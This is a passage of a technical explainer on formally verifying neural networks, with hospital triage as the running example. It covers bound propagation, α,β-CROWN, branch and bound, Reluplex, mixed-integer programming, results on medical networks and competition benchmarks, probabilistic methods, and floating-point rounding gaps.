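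The result is a formula like 0.52d + 1.48h − 0.82, however many layers the network has. Its lowest value is easy to find because it occurs when each input with a positive coefficient is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the top.

To draw the lines, the verifier first needs a range for the input to each undecided unit, such as −0.95 to 0.3 for a₂. It can find each range by treating the unit as the network's output and running the same backward calculation on the layers before it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, note that one backward pass takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient, a step repeated constantly during training.

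Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give a higher one. A refinement called α-CROWN improves the α values with a few steps of gradient ascent. It can stop at any time because the bound is valid at every step.

If the network has a separate score for each class, as in the previous section, the verifier applies the method to the difference between the emergency score and each other score.

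### Branch and bound

Bounds and splits together make up branch and bound. The verifier tries to prove the property for the whole region, splits the problem if the bound is too low, and then does the same with each part. Simplified, the main loop looks like this:

```
verify(region, time_limit):
    search the region for a counterexample using gradients
    if the search finds one: return COUNTEREXAMPLE

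    to_do = [region]
    while to_do is not empty:
        if the time limit has passed: return UNDECIDED
        take a piece from to_do
        bound = lower bound on the score over the piece
        if bound > 0: continue       # property holds for this piece
        candidate = the patient where the bound is lowest
        if network(candidate) <= 0: return COUNTEREXAMPLE
        split the piece in two and add both parts to to_do
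    return PROVED
```

Li and colleagues describe the same order for α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. It begins with a gradient search like the one described earlier, because many false properties have counterexamples that are quick to find. It then calculates one bound for the whole region and starts splitting only if that bound is inconclusive. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

Testing the candidate would have shortened the first hand calculation. The straight-line bound reaches its lowest value, −0.43, for a patient with a saturation of 85% and a heart rate of 60. The original network gives this patient a score of −0.05, so the patient is a counterexample and the verifier could have stopped without splitting a₂. The changed network gives the same patient a positive score, 0.025, despite the negative bound, so the verifier would have had to continue.

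When the verifier splits on a unit, it should also use the condition that defines each side. On the side where a₂ is zero, the score is d + h − 0.7. The lowest value of this formula over the whole region is 0.05, at a saturation of 85% and a heart rate of 60. But a patient with those readings has a positive z and belongs on the other side. Ruling that patient out raised the bound to 0.1 in the hand calculation.

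Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a fast way to do this during bound propagation. Since z is never positive on this side, adding a multiple of it cannot raise the score. For any β of 0 or more,

score ≥ (d + h − 0.7) + β(d − h − 0.7)

With β = 0, the lowest value is 0.05. Setting β to 1 cancels the h terms, leaving 2d − 1.4, and raises the lowest value to 0.1. The program adjusts β by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does with α.

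The same method can identify empty cases. Suppose the verifier needlessly split on a₁. The side where a₁ is zero requires d + h − 0.6 to be 0 or less, but in this region that sum is always at least 0.15. Adding β(d + h − 0.6) therefore raises the bound by at least 0.15β, so the bound grows without limit as β increases, which shows that the case contains no patients. CROWN alone can't detect empty cases, so earlier verifiers that used it needed a slower solver to rule them out.

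Computing each bound quickly matters because a hard problem can have a very large number of cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an older one that uses a linear-programming solver for every bound. Both methods used the same rule for choosing which unit to split. They were tested on 100 robustness properties of a network that classifies small colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per property.

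| | Older method | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 2,368 seconds | 226 seconds |
| Average number of branches | 1,021 | 509,609 |
| Properties unfinished after an hour | 36% | 6% |

The new method examined about 500 times as many branches in a tenth of the time, mainly because a graphics processor can calculate thousands of bounds at once. The figures for the older method come from its developers, so differences in hardware may account for some of the gap.

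**Splitting an input range.** A verifier can also divide the region itself, for example into patients with a heart rate below 110 and those above it. Within a narrower range, fewer units are undecided and the straight lines fit more closely. Repeatedly halving the heart-rate range proves the property for the changed network in four splits:

| Heart rates in the lower half | Straight-line bound |
|---|---|
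| 60 to 160 (whole region) | −0.07 |
| 60 to 110 | −0.05 |
| 60 to 85 | −0.025 |
| 60 to 72.5 | 0 |
| 60 to 66.25 | 0.02 |

At each split, the upper half has a positive bound and needs no more work. The lower half from 60 to 72.5 needs one more split, because its bound is 0 and the property requires a score above 0.

α,β-CROWN offers several rules for choosing which input to split. The simplest takes the input with the widest range. Another multiplies the width of each range by the size of that input's coefficient in the lower bound, since a large product suggests that the input has a strong effect on the score. In this example, both rules start with the heart rate. Halving the saturation range would have needed only three splits, and splitting on a₂ needed one. The rules are quick guesses, and Li and colleagues say that the more elaborate one does not always help.

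Input splitting works well for a classifier that reads a few measurements, but it becomes inefficient with many inputs. Cutting each of eight input ranges into ten parts gives 100 million pieces, although the verifier only has to split the ones that remain undecided. For images with thousands of pixels, verifiers usually split on the network's units instead.

The order in which the verifier checks the pieces matters mainly when the property is false, because the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. If the property is true, it has to deal with every piece. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each piece is to contain a counterexample from how far its bound is below 0 and how many splits produced it. They count the splits because a bound below 0 is less likely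 to be a false alarm after many of them.

On 690 problems with image classifiers, the program was up to 80 times as fast as existing tools. The gains were largest on false properties, so this kind of ordering would most help a hospital that suspects its classifier breaks a limit.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Modern work on exact verification largely began with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers originally stored its advice in a table that took up more than 2 gigabytes. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

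Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that these tests could not rule out faults between the tested points. Each network had 300 ReLU units, while the exact tools of the time could handle only about 10 to 20 units in a single layer.

The program Reluplex searches for a counterexample by starting with an inconsistent candidate and repairing it. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and fall within given ranges. Reluplex stores the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

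In the original two-input network, Reluplex searches the region for a patient with a score of 0 or less. Suppose it starts with a saturation of 85% and a heart rate of 60, so that z is 0.05, and sets a₂ to 0. The score is then 0.05, which is too high. Raising a₂ to 0.025 brings the score down to 0, but a₂ must equal ReLU(0.05), which is 0.05. Setting a₂ to 0.05 fixes this and lowers the score to −0.05. Every condition now holds, so the program has found a genuine counterexample without any splits.

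On the changed network, no repairs can succeed because no counterexample exists. After trying to repair a unit a set number of times (five in the experiments), Reluplex splits on it. The simplex method then searches each side of the split for a solution. If neither side has one, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the aircraft networks. One was the rule from the previous section that a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on. Reluplex proved this rule for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours in total. Under another rule, one network that had just advised a weak left turn should repeat that advice or report no conflict if the aircraft were far apart in height. Reluplex found a counterexample, in which the network's output differed from the original table. The fault had also appeared in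 simulations, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

Thirty-five networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A hospital could also find that a counterexample comes from a badly written rule rather than a dangerous network.

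Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, combines this kind of search with bound propagation and branch and bound. The aircraft networks are still a common test for verifiers. Reluplex took about 50 hours to prove that one network reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far away. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, an example for the 2026 version of the engineering software MATLAB, uses input splitting to check the same property.

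### Mixed-integer programming

General-purpose optimisation programs can also verify a network if someone describes each ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1. For a₂, let b be 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The unit's output then has to satisfy four conditions:

a₂ ≥ 0

a₂ ≥ z

a₂ ≤ 0.3b

a₂ ≤ z + 0.95(1 − b)

If b is 0, the first and third conditions force a₂ to be 0. If b is 1, the second and fourth force a₂ to equal z. The program looks for the lowest score that satisfies all the conditions. This is a mixed-integer program, because b must be a whole number while the patient's readings can vary continuously.

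Optimisation programs usually begin by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. The highest a₂ that the conditions then allow is 0.24(z + 0.95), the straight line used earlier. Fixing b at 0 and then at 1 is the same as splitting on the unit.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several methods that had seemed unrelated were all forms of branch and bound. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues used the mixed-integer description to develop a family of such algorithms that includes the earlier methods as special cases. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate bounds, what they split and which piece they examine next.

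Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on eight simple properties of the aircraft networks. Gurobi solved three within about a second each but didn't solve the other five within four hours. According to its records, it was fast only when it didn't need to split. The comparison somewhat understates what Gurobi's approach can do, because the researchers used one very large constant in place of limits such as 0.3 and 0.95, which keeps the description correct but makes the first bound much looser.

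Besides giving a yes-or-no answer, mixed-integer programming can calculate exactly how far an input can change before a network assigns it a different class. Troxell and colleagues calculate this distance and then set test problems just inside it, where the class stays the same but this is hard to prove.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

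Bound propagation is sound because each line it uses stays on the correct side of the ReLU. It is incomplete without splitting, as the changed network showed.

Branch and bound with splits on ReLU units is both sound and complete. A network has a finite number of units, and each split removes the bend from one of them. Once a piece contains no undecided units, the score is a linear formula there, and the verifier can calculate its exact minimum. If the minimum is 0 or less, the patient at that point is a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds for the piece. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that their version is sound and complete.

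MathWorks notes that β-CROWN is complete only if every part of the network is piecewise linear, meaning made of straight pieces, as a ReLU is. Some networks use smooth curves such as the sigmoid instead. Splitting can make the verifier's straight lines fit a curve more closely, but a gap always remains, so the verifier may keep splitting without reaching an answer if the true minimum is extremely close to 0.

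Input splitting can have the same problem even with ReLUs. Suppose the lowest score in the region is exactly 0 and only one patient has it. The pieces around this patient keep shrinking, but none ever has a lower bound above 0. The verifier can finish only if it tests that exact patient or splits on the remaining units.

In practice, even a complete verifier has a time limit and may return "undecided". The verifier is still sound. The pieces it has proved remain proved, and the lowest bound among all the pieces is still a valid lower bound on the score. But a hospital shouldn't count "undecided" as a pass, because the unfinished pieces may contain a patient for whom the classifier breaks the limit.

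Both terms describe an algorithm that uses exact arithmetic. Rounding errors and programming mistakes can still make an actual verifier give a wrong answer.

### Why the cost can double with each unit

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n units can give 2ⁿ. A computer that solved a million cases a second would need about a second for 20 undecided units, 13 days for 40 and more than 36,000 years for 60.

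A cleverer algorithm could avoid many of these cases, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows how to find them quickly in every case. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

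The researchers first showed that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, because checking it only requires running the network once. They then proved that finding one can be hard by turning 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network.

In 3-SAT, someone has to choose true or false for each of many statements so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition involves three of the statements and is met if at least one of them has the required value, as in "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can calculate "C is false" as 1 − C. A single ReLU can then check a whole condition with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

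y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The value y is 0 if all three parts are 0, and exactly 1 if any of them is 1. The network adds up the y values for all n conditions, so its output reaches n only if every condition is met. A counterexample to the property "the output is always below n" is therefore a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The researchers added a few more ReLUs to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

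Networks trained on real data are often easier to verify than these constructed ones. In the aircraft experiments, after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the tighter ranges often settled the rest. For the property that needed the deepest search, Reluplex never had more than 69 splits in force at once in a network of 300 units.

A wider region is also harder to check because it leaves more units undecided. Reluplex failed to finish on only two of the ten aircraft properties. It did not finish one of them for four of the 45 networks. The other covered the full range of all five inputs, and Reluplex did not finish it for the only network it applied to. A clinical hard limit covers a similarly wide region, so proving one usually takes more work than proving a claim about small changes to one patient's readings.

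## What verifiers have shown on medical networks, and which models they can handle

Researchers have applied verifiers to several medical networks for tasks close to triage: predicting blood glucose, choosing an antibiotic dose, detecting seizures and abnormal heart rhythms, and classifying small medical images. These studies show what kinds of fault a verifier can find in a clinical network. Evidence about the size and type of network a verifier can handle comes mainly from the annual verifier contest, where most problems are not medical.

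### Insulin and predicted glucose

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically, using a model that predicts the patient's future glucose. In a 2020 paper, *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Taisa Kushner, Sriram Sankaranarayanan and Marc Breton trained neural networks to make this prediction, using real patients' data. They used bounds on the networks' outputs to check whether more insulin, with everything else unchanged, could ever raise the predicted glucose.

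Networks trained in the usual way made accurate predictions but broke this rule. The researchers found a way to train networks that obeyed it with little loss of accuracy.

A likely cause of the fault is that people often inject insulin before a meal, so in the records large doses tend to come just before a rise in glucose. A network can predict well by learning this pattern, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. But if a pump used the network to compare possible doses, the network would wrongly predict that more insulin raises glucose.

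### A vancomycin dose that stays below the toxic level

Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Sirman and colleagues trained a network to choose the dose every 12 hours from five inputs: blood concentration of the drug, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units, and about 9,000 parameters (weights and added constants).

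The researchers wanted to prove that the concentration would never exceed the toxic level, however many doses the network gave. A verifier analyses only the network and does not model how a drug moves through the body, so they first had to restate this goal as a property of a single dose.

They used a simple model that treats the body as one container. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

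C(t) = D × kₐ/(V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the volume of the container, kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ is the rate at which it removes it. The concentration peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). Doubling the dose doubles the peak, so the peak is K × D for some fixed number K. If the blood already contains a concentration c, the dose is safe when

c + K × D ≤ toxic level

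This is a linear condition on the network's input and output, which a verifier can check. Suppose, with invented values, that kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. A dose of 1,000 mg then raises the concentration by at most 15.5 mg per litre, about two and a half hours later. If the toxic level is 20 mg per litre and the patient's concentration is already 8 mg per litre, the network's dose must not exceed about 775 mg.

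The result for one dose extends to any number of doses if each dose peaks before the next one is due, because the drug left from earlier doses can then only decline. The network takes the remaining concentration as input, and its next dose can add no more than the difference between that concentration and the toxic level. The same argument applies to every later dose.

Sirman and colleagues proved this part in Rocq, a theorem prover, and used the verifier Marabou to check the condition on the network. Daggitt and colleagues divide the work the same way for controllers in general. One proof shows that the network has a certain property, and another shows that any controller with that property keeps the whole system safe. They point out that tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings usually give guarantees only for a limited period. Triage needs only the first proof if the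 limit concerns a single decision made from one set of readings.

Besides the temperature range, the proof is limited to patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and have a white cell count from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Many healthy adults have lower counts, as do some patients whose count has dropped during a severe infection.

At the toxic level, the only safe dose is zero, but the researchers had built the network so that its output was always greater than zero. For the top 1% of the concentration range, they therefore required only that the dose be below a tiny amount, which they count as no dose.

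The result demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about treating patients. The roughly 2,400 training examples came from a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, with doses set by a fixed rule. The researchers did not evaluate how well the network doses. A network that always gave doses near zero would also satisfy the safety property without curing anyone.

The model of the body also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Each run of the verifier uses fixed values of kₐ, kₑ and V, so a patient whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly needs a new run. The theorem's running total includes only the network's own doses, so any drug left from earlier treatment affects the first dose but not the later ones. The paper gives no running time for the verifier.

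### Seizure and heart-rhythm detectors

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, made trained networks easier to verify. Their medical examples were 23 networks that detect epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity and 14 that detect abnormal heartbeats, each for one patient. All were small convolutional networks, which apply the same few weights at every point along the signal.

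Their method goes through a network one layer at a time, shrinking the weights and reducing as many as possible to zero without changing the class the network gives to any recording in a validation set. With fewer nonzero weights, there are fewer places where the verifier's bounds can become loose.

The property was local robustness to small changes in a recording.

| | Seizures | Heart rhythm |
|---|---|---|
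| Inputs per network | 2,048 | 320 |
| Average accuracy before the change | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Average accuracy after the change | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Largest increase in recordings verified | 24 times | 34 times |

The increase in the last row may be less impressive than it sounds, because an increase can look enormous when the original number is close to zero. The researchers also tested networks that classify handwritten digits, where the largest increase was 76 times because the verifier had proved robustness for one of the 200 test images before the change and for 76 after it.

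The running times are for the digit networks only. The largest of these in the main comparison has eight layers of 200 units. When each pixel could change by up to 0.05, the slower of two verifiers took an average of 173 seconds per image on this network, down from 335.

Both of those verifiers are incomplete. Baninajjar and colleagues also ran Marabou, which is complete, on their smallest digit network, which has two layers of 50 units. They gave Marabou ten minutes for each of 1,800 checks, one for every combination of an image and a wrong digit.

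| Result | Original network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 41 | 1,237 |
| Counterexample found | 805 | 275 |
| Out of time | 954 | 288 |

In 269 of the checks, the original network had a counterexample and the verifier proved the modified one robust, so the method changed the network's behavior as well as making proofs easier. On larger digit-recognition networks, more than three quarters of the checks timed out.

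The method preserves the class assigned to every patient in the validation set, but a triage classifier's validation set may include hardly anyone with very low oxygen. The modified network could therefore break a limit that the original obeyed, so the hospital would have to verify the modified version.

### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam checked four small networks in their undated manuscript, *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*. Two detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with about 83% accuracy, and two sort skin lesions into seven classes, with 69% and 71% accuracy. The researchers took images that the networks had classified correctly and checked whether changing each pixel independently, or changing the brightness of the whole image uniformly, could alter the predicted class.

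They gave the same 320 problems to Marabou and α,β-CROWN. The two verifiers agreed on all 249 problems that both decided. Marabou had two minutes per problem and left the other 71 undecided. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of these, proving the property in 6 and finding a counterexample in 62. (The overall totals in the manuscript differ slightly from this breakdown.)

So when Marabou returned no answer, the network usually violated the property. The sample is small and the problems involve images, but the result supports the warning against counting "undecided" as a pass.

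DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam also report that brightness changes caused more failures than pixel changes. They suggest that this is because brightness changes are more realistic, but a simpler explanation is that the brightness changes were allowed to be larger. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, they allowed pixel changes of 1 to 5 levels and brightness changes of 5 or 10. Making a whole image up to 5 levels brighter is one way of changing every pixel by up to 5 levels, so at equal sizes, any brightness change that fooled a network would also count as a successful pixel change.

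The images are only 28 by 28 pixels, while a hospital X-ray has millions of pixels. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool that can also be used on larger medical images, such as X-rays in which a network outlines the lungs. The tool uses a probabilistic method for these images because exact verification is infeasible. The paper's own experiments include no medical images.

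### Network sizes in the 2025 contest

The contest report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. These six sets show the range of networks:

| Problem set | What the network does | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 30 | 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 5 | 13,000 |
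| Collins RUL | Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies small colour photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million |
| ViT | Classifies photographs with a small transformer | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies larger photographs | 150,000 | 138 million |

The contest caps the combined time limits in each problem set at six hours, so a tool has 20 seconds for each safeNLP problem, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu, and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 or ViT. A hospital checking one clinical limit on one network could let the verifier run for days.

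On the 16 main problem sets, the tools reached these totals:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

"Incorrect results" includes reported violations without a valid counterexample. Not every tool entered every problem set, so the totals partly reflect how many each one attempted. The totals also reflect performance on small networks more than large ones, because safeNLP, which uses small networks, supplied 1,080 problems.

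Unlike the others, SobolBox reports a property as true if it finds no violation after sampling inputs throughout the region and refining the most extreme results. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers also scored the contest with a rule that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of violating the property. Under that rule, SobolBox had 437 incorrect results and α,β-CROWN still had none.

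### Small networks on tabular data

Networks that take a few measurements as input are the best candidates for exact verification. A triage network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three classes has about 4,900 parameters, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network.

Most contest problems concern small changes to one input. The cersyve problems are closer to checking a hard limit because they require a property to hold for every possible state of a simple controlled system. Their networks have 2 to 6 inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

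In experiments by Tumlin and colleagues on a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units, verification quickly became harder as the regions widened. The network makes predictions about people from census data, and the tool checked whether similar people would get the same prediction regardless of a sensitive attribute such as sex. With all other inputs fixed, the tool verified this property for 87% of people, taking an average of 0.7 seconds each. When the other inputs could vary by up to 0.10, the share fell to 27% and the average time rose to 99 seconds.

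The choice of method also matters for small networks. In another experiment, Tumlin and colleagues compared ways of checking one rule on 20 ACAS Xu problems. MathWorks' interval bounds proved the rule on none of them. NNV's exact method proved it on 8 and found 3 violations, but did not finish the other 9 within 15 minutes. NNV's approximate method proved it on 10, also found 3 violations and left 7 undecided, taking 0.7 seconds on average.

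For a triage network of this size, a hospital can therefore reasonably expect a verifier to find a proof or a counterexample for many limits, but not for all of them. If the first attempt times out, the hospital can try another verifier, split the region into narrower ranges or allow more time.

### Tree ensembles

Many models for tabular patient data are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree compares readings with fixed thresholds to produce a number, and the model adds these numbers up. Verifiers for neural networks don't usually accept tree ensembles directly, but the same ideas apply, and verification is often easier because the output changes only at the thresholds.

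Take an invented model with three trees that classifies a patient as an emergency if the total is above 0:

- Tree 1 adds 1.0 if the saturation is 87% or below, and subtracts 1.0 otherwise.
- Tree 2 subtracts 0.8 if the heart rate is below 65, and adds 0.2 otherwise.
- Tree 3 subtracts 0.4 if the heart rate is above 110, and adds 0.1 otherwise.

For patients with a saturation of 85% or below, tree 1 always adds 1.0. Adding the lowest result of each tree gives 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2, but this is inconclusive because it would require a heart rate both below 65 and above 110. The verifier can instead check three heart rate ranges separately. The total is 0.3 below 65, 1.3 from 65 to 110, and 0.8 above 110, so the model obeys the limit.

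A real ensemble may have hundreds of trees with many thresholds for each reading, so there are too many combinations to list. Verifiers for tree ensembles use bounds, splitting or mixed-integer programming to avoid checking most of them. The worst case is still hard because an exact search for inputs that change an ensemble's answer is NP-complete, as Alex Kantchelian and colleagues proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016).

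### Networks that read time series

A network that follows a patient over time has many more inputs. The intensive-care models that Pias and colleagues tested use 17 measurements over 48 hours, or 816 values if each is recorded once an hour.

The Collins RUL networks are of similar width. Collins Aerospace supplied them to the contest, along with three kinds of property. The first is robustness to small changes in the sensor data, and the second is monotonicity around a recorded example. The third, an "if-then" property, requires the prediction to stay within a given range whenever the inputs stay within theirs, so it resembles a clinical limit. On 62 of these problems, NNV proved the property in 10, found a violation in 47 and left 5 undecided, taking 0.29 seconds on average.

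These are convolutional networks with ReLU units. The LSTMs in the intensive-care study use smooth activation functions and multiply values together, so even branch and bound may never reach an answer, and the bounds tend to loosen with each added hour of data.

### Image networks

Verifiers can check image networks with millions of parameters, but only for small changes to one image at a time. For VGGNet16, the largest network in the table above, some problems involve changing just one pixel. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who supplied the CIFAR-100 problems, left out those provable with a simple bound, so results on this set would understate the tools' success on ordinary images.

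A clinical limit would be difficult to write for an image network even with a faster verifier. Every patient with a saturation of 85% or below falls within a range of one input, but nobody can describe every X-ray that shows a collapsed lung as ranges of pixel values. Proofs about medical images therefore start from individual images.

### Language models

Language models use the transformer design. The transformers in the contest, called ViT networks, have two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters, while current language models have billions. The ViT networks' developers simplified them to make verification easier, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs is about 60%. NNV3 does not yet handle attention, the central operation in a transformer, or models that generate text one word at a time.

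The safeNLP benchmark takes a more limited approach. One of its two networks classifies queries to medical chatbots and could filter them before they reach a larger system. Researchers wrote many versions of each example sentence with the same meaning, then used an existing language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing all versions of a sentence, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in that box.

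The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. A patient may also phrase the same query in a way that falls outside the box. In tests of ChatGPT Health and similar models, changing only the format of the question was enough to change the triage advice. A verifier would have to cover all such variations, which do not form simple ranges.

### Spreading the work over several processors

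Large networks can fill the memory of the graphics processor that runs the verifier. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods for training large models to split the memory use between two processors.

Tensor parallelism divides the weights and calculations between processors. On a very wide network with one hidden layer, it nearly halved peak memory, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. To avoid constant communication between the processors, the researchers replaced some of the bounds inside the divided layers with interval bounds, which made the results much looser on deeper networks. The bounds for one six-layer network remained valid but moved by as much as 792, which would make most proofs impossible.

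The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. The bounds were identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Neither saving helps much with branch and bound, where the verifier stores an adjustable slope for each undecided unit in every case it is working on. For one small digit network, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights slightly increased memory use. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes.

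A hospital verifying a triage network with a few thousand parameters is likely to be limited by time rather than memory. It can reduce the time by dividing the input region instead of the network. One computer could check heart rates from 20 to 100 while another checks 100 to 250, and the property holds for the whole region if both checks succeed.

### Probabilistic verification

When a network is too large for exact verification, some tools offer a probabilistic result instead. NNV3's probabilistic method works with any type of network because it only needs to run the network on sample inputs.

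The tool first searches randomly for a counterexample. If it finds none, it trains a simpler model to approximate the network and calculates the range of that model's outputs. It then measures how much the two models' outputs differ on a fresh random sample, called the calibration set, and widens the range to allow for errors of that size. If the widened range contains no forbidden output, the tool reports that the property holds.

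Tumlin and colleagues tested this on three properties of an object detector. Each test took about two minutes and required 9,230 calibration samples. The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of new inputs drawn at random in the same way as the calibration samples will give an output inside the range. The confidence is below 100% because there is a small chance that the calibration set was misleading.

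Simple random testing would provide a similar guarantee. If about 6,900 random inputs produce no failures, the arithmetic behind the rule of three also gives 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The calculated range has other uses, such as checking several properties at once, but it gives no stronger guarantee for a single yes-or-no limit.

The method's probabilistic result allows failures in up to one random input in 1,000, whereas an exact proof of the oxygen limit rules out a failure anywhere in the region. Because real patients are not random inputs, the remaining failures could affect a much larger share of patients, as they could with random testing.

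## What a proof does not cover

A verifier's proof covers one network file, one region of inputs and one output condition. It does not cover patients whose inputs fall outside that region. The hospital wants to know whether staff will see a patient with dangerously low oxygen in time, which also depends on the computer running the network, the correctness of the verifier, the software that delivers the readings and the wording of the limit.

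### Rounding on the deployed computer

Most verifiers ignore the rounding in a computer's arithmetic. The usual format, 32-bit floating point, keeps about seven significant digits. Suppose the last step of a network adds three terms:

score = 1000 + 0.00002 − 1000

In exact arithmetic the score is 0.00002, so the rule "the score is always above 0" holds for this patient. But near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. A computer that works from left to right rounds 1000.00002 to 1000, subtracts 1000 and gets 0, so the patient is no longer classed as an emergency. A computer that cancels the two large terms first gets about 0.00002 instead.

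An ONNX network file does not necessarily fix the order of operations, so two hospitals could get different results from the same file. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports such differences for some counterexamples, which broke a property on one machine but not on another.

Rounding can also break monotonicity. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a network unit that computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic its output never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

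Such small differences rarely change a verdict on ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues translated contest problems into C, a programming language that fixes these details, and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of 208 broken properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This test covered only violations, but the contest's scores suggest that proofs are rarely affected either. Excluding SobolBox, which only samples, the other six tools lost credit for 51 of their 6,432 proofs (0.8%) when the organisers accepted counterexamples within a millionth of violating a property. Those proofs may be correct in exact arithmetic, but the margin is too small to rely on.

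The simplest way to allow for rounding error is to prove a margin, for example that the emergency score leads by at least 0.001 instead of just being higher. If a network's values stay below 2, each rounding changes a value by less than one ten-millionth. Even a thousand such errors in the same direction add up to less than 0.0001, unless large weights magnify them.

Large weights can defeat this remedy. If a network multiplies the score in the example above by 50,000, the result is 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 on the computer that works from left to right. Later layers could use that difference to switch to another class by a wide margin. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and behave differently as a result. With these networks, they misled every verifier they tested.

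A verifier can be "sound" in two senses. It can allow for rounding in its own calculations and so correctly bound the network's exact output, or it can bound the output of the deployed network, which has rounding errors of its own. The first does not guarantee the second. The networks used to demonstrate this gap were built as attacks, and nothing in ordinary training favors such networks. The gap matters most to a hospital that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust.

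*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) proposes two more thorough remedies. Developers can use a quantized network, which computes with whole numbers and so avoids floating-point error, or they can model the rounding exactly in both the verifier and the deployed program.

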